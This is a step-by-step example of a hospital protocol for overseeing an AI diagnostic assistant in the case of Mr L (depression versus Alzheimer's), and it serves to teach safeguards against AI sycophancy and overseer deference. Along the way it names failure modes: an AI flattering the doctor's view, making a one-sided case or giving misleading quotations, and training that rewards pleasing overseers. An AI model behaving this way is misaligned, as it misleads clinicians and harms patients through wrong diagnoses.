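1. Before opening the AI's report, the doctor records that she is 80% sure of depression and 20% sure of Alzheimer's. She keeps a small chance for other causes, which the calculations ignore. She also writes that a poor memory test would be three times as likely with Alzheimer's as with depression. Answering first guards against deference, and experiments support it. Setting the weight of a test in advance is an untested addition that guards against explaining away an unwelcome result.

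2. An assistant removes the doctor's opinion from the file and sends the rest to the AI. The AI must give the strongest evidence for and against each diagnosis, with page references and no recommendation. Withholding her opinion guards against sycophancy, and asking for both sides guards against a one-sided case. The report includes Mr L's tearfulness and his poor result on a memory test.

3. The doctor opens the file at the pages that matter most and then reads several others that the assistant picked at random. The first check should catch false or misleading quotations. The random pages give her a chance to find evidence that the AI left out.

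4. She now puts depression at 70%, but the weight she set for the memory test implies 57%. She had discounted the test because Mr L was tired. She asks whether she would have raised this objection if he had done well, and realises that she wouldn't have. She had also accepted his tearfulness that same afternoon as a sign of depression without considering his tiredness. She revises her estimate to 57%. This step should catch biased weighing. If she had found a real fault in the test, she would have been right to keep the higher figure and record why.

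5. A colleague who began at 20% for depression reviews the evidence separately. He gives the test the same weight and ends at about 8%. They don't take an average or try to persuade each other. Instead, they order a brain scan and a blood test for an underactive thyroid, because the evidence so far cannot settle their disagreement. A second view should catch mistakes that depend on one person's prior belief, and the blood test covers the possibility that both diagnoses are wrong.

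6. An AI judge from another developer inspects the file without seeing either doctor's verdict. They ask it to find any dates that help to separate the two diagnoses. It finds a note that Mr L's forgetfulness began a year before his low mood, and both doctors check the page themselves. This should catch evidence that everyone else overlooked, while keeping the judge from deferring to them.

7. The scan supports Alzheimer's, the thyroid test is normal, and a specialist confirms the diagnosis. The hospital stores the first estimates, the revised ones and the outcome. Across many cases, including some with deliberate errors, it calculates how often overseers accept right and wrong answers. It also uses a measure from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which is how often people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts them with a wrong one. These records should expose safeguards that make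 people feel careful without improving their judgment. The hospital sends the developer the confirmed diagnosis, not the doctor's approval, so that further training doesn't reward the system for pleasing her.
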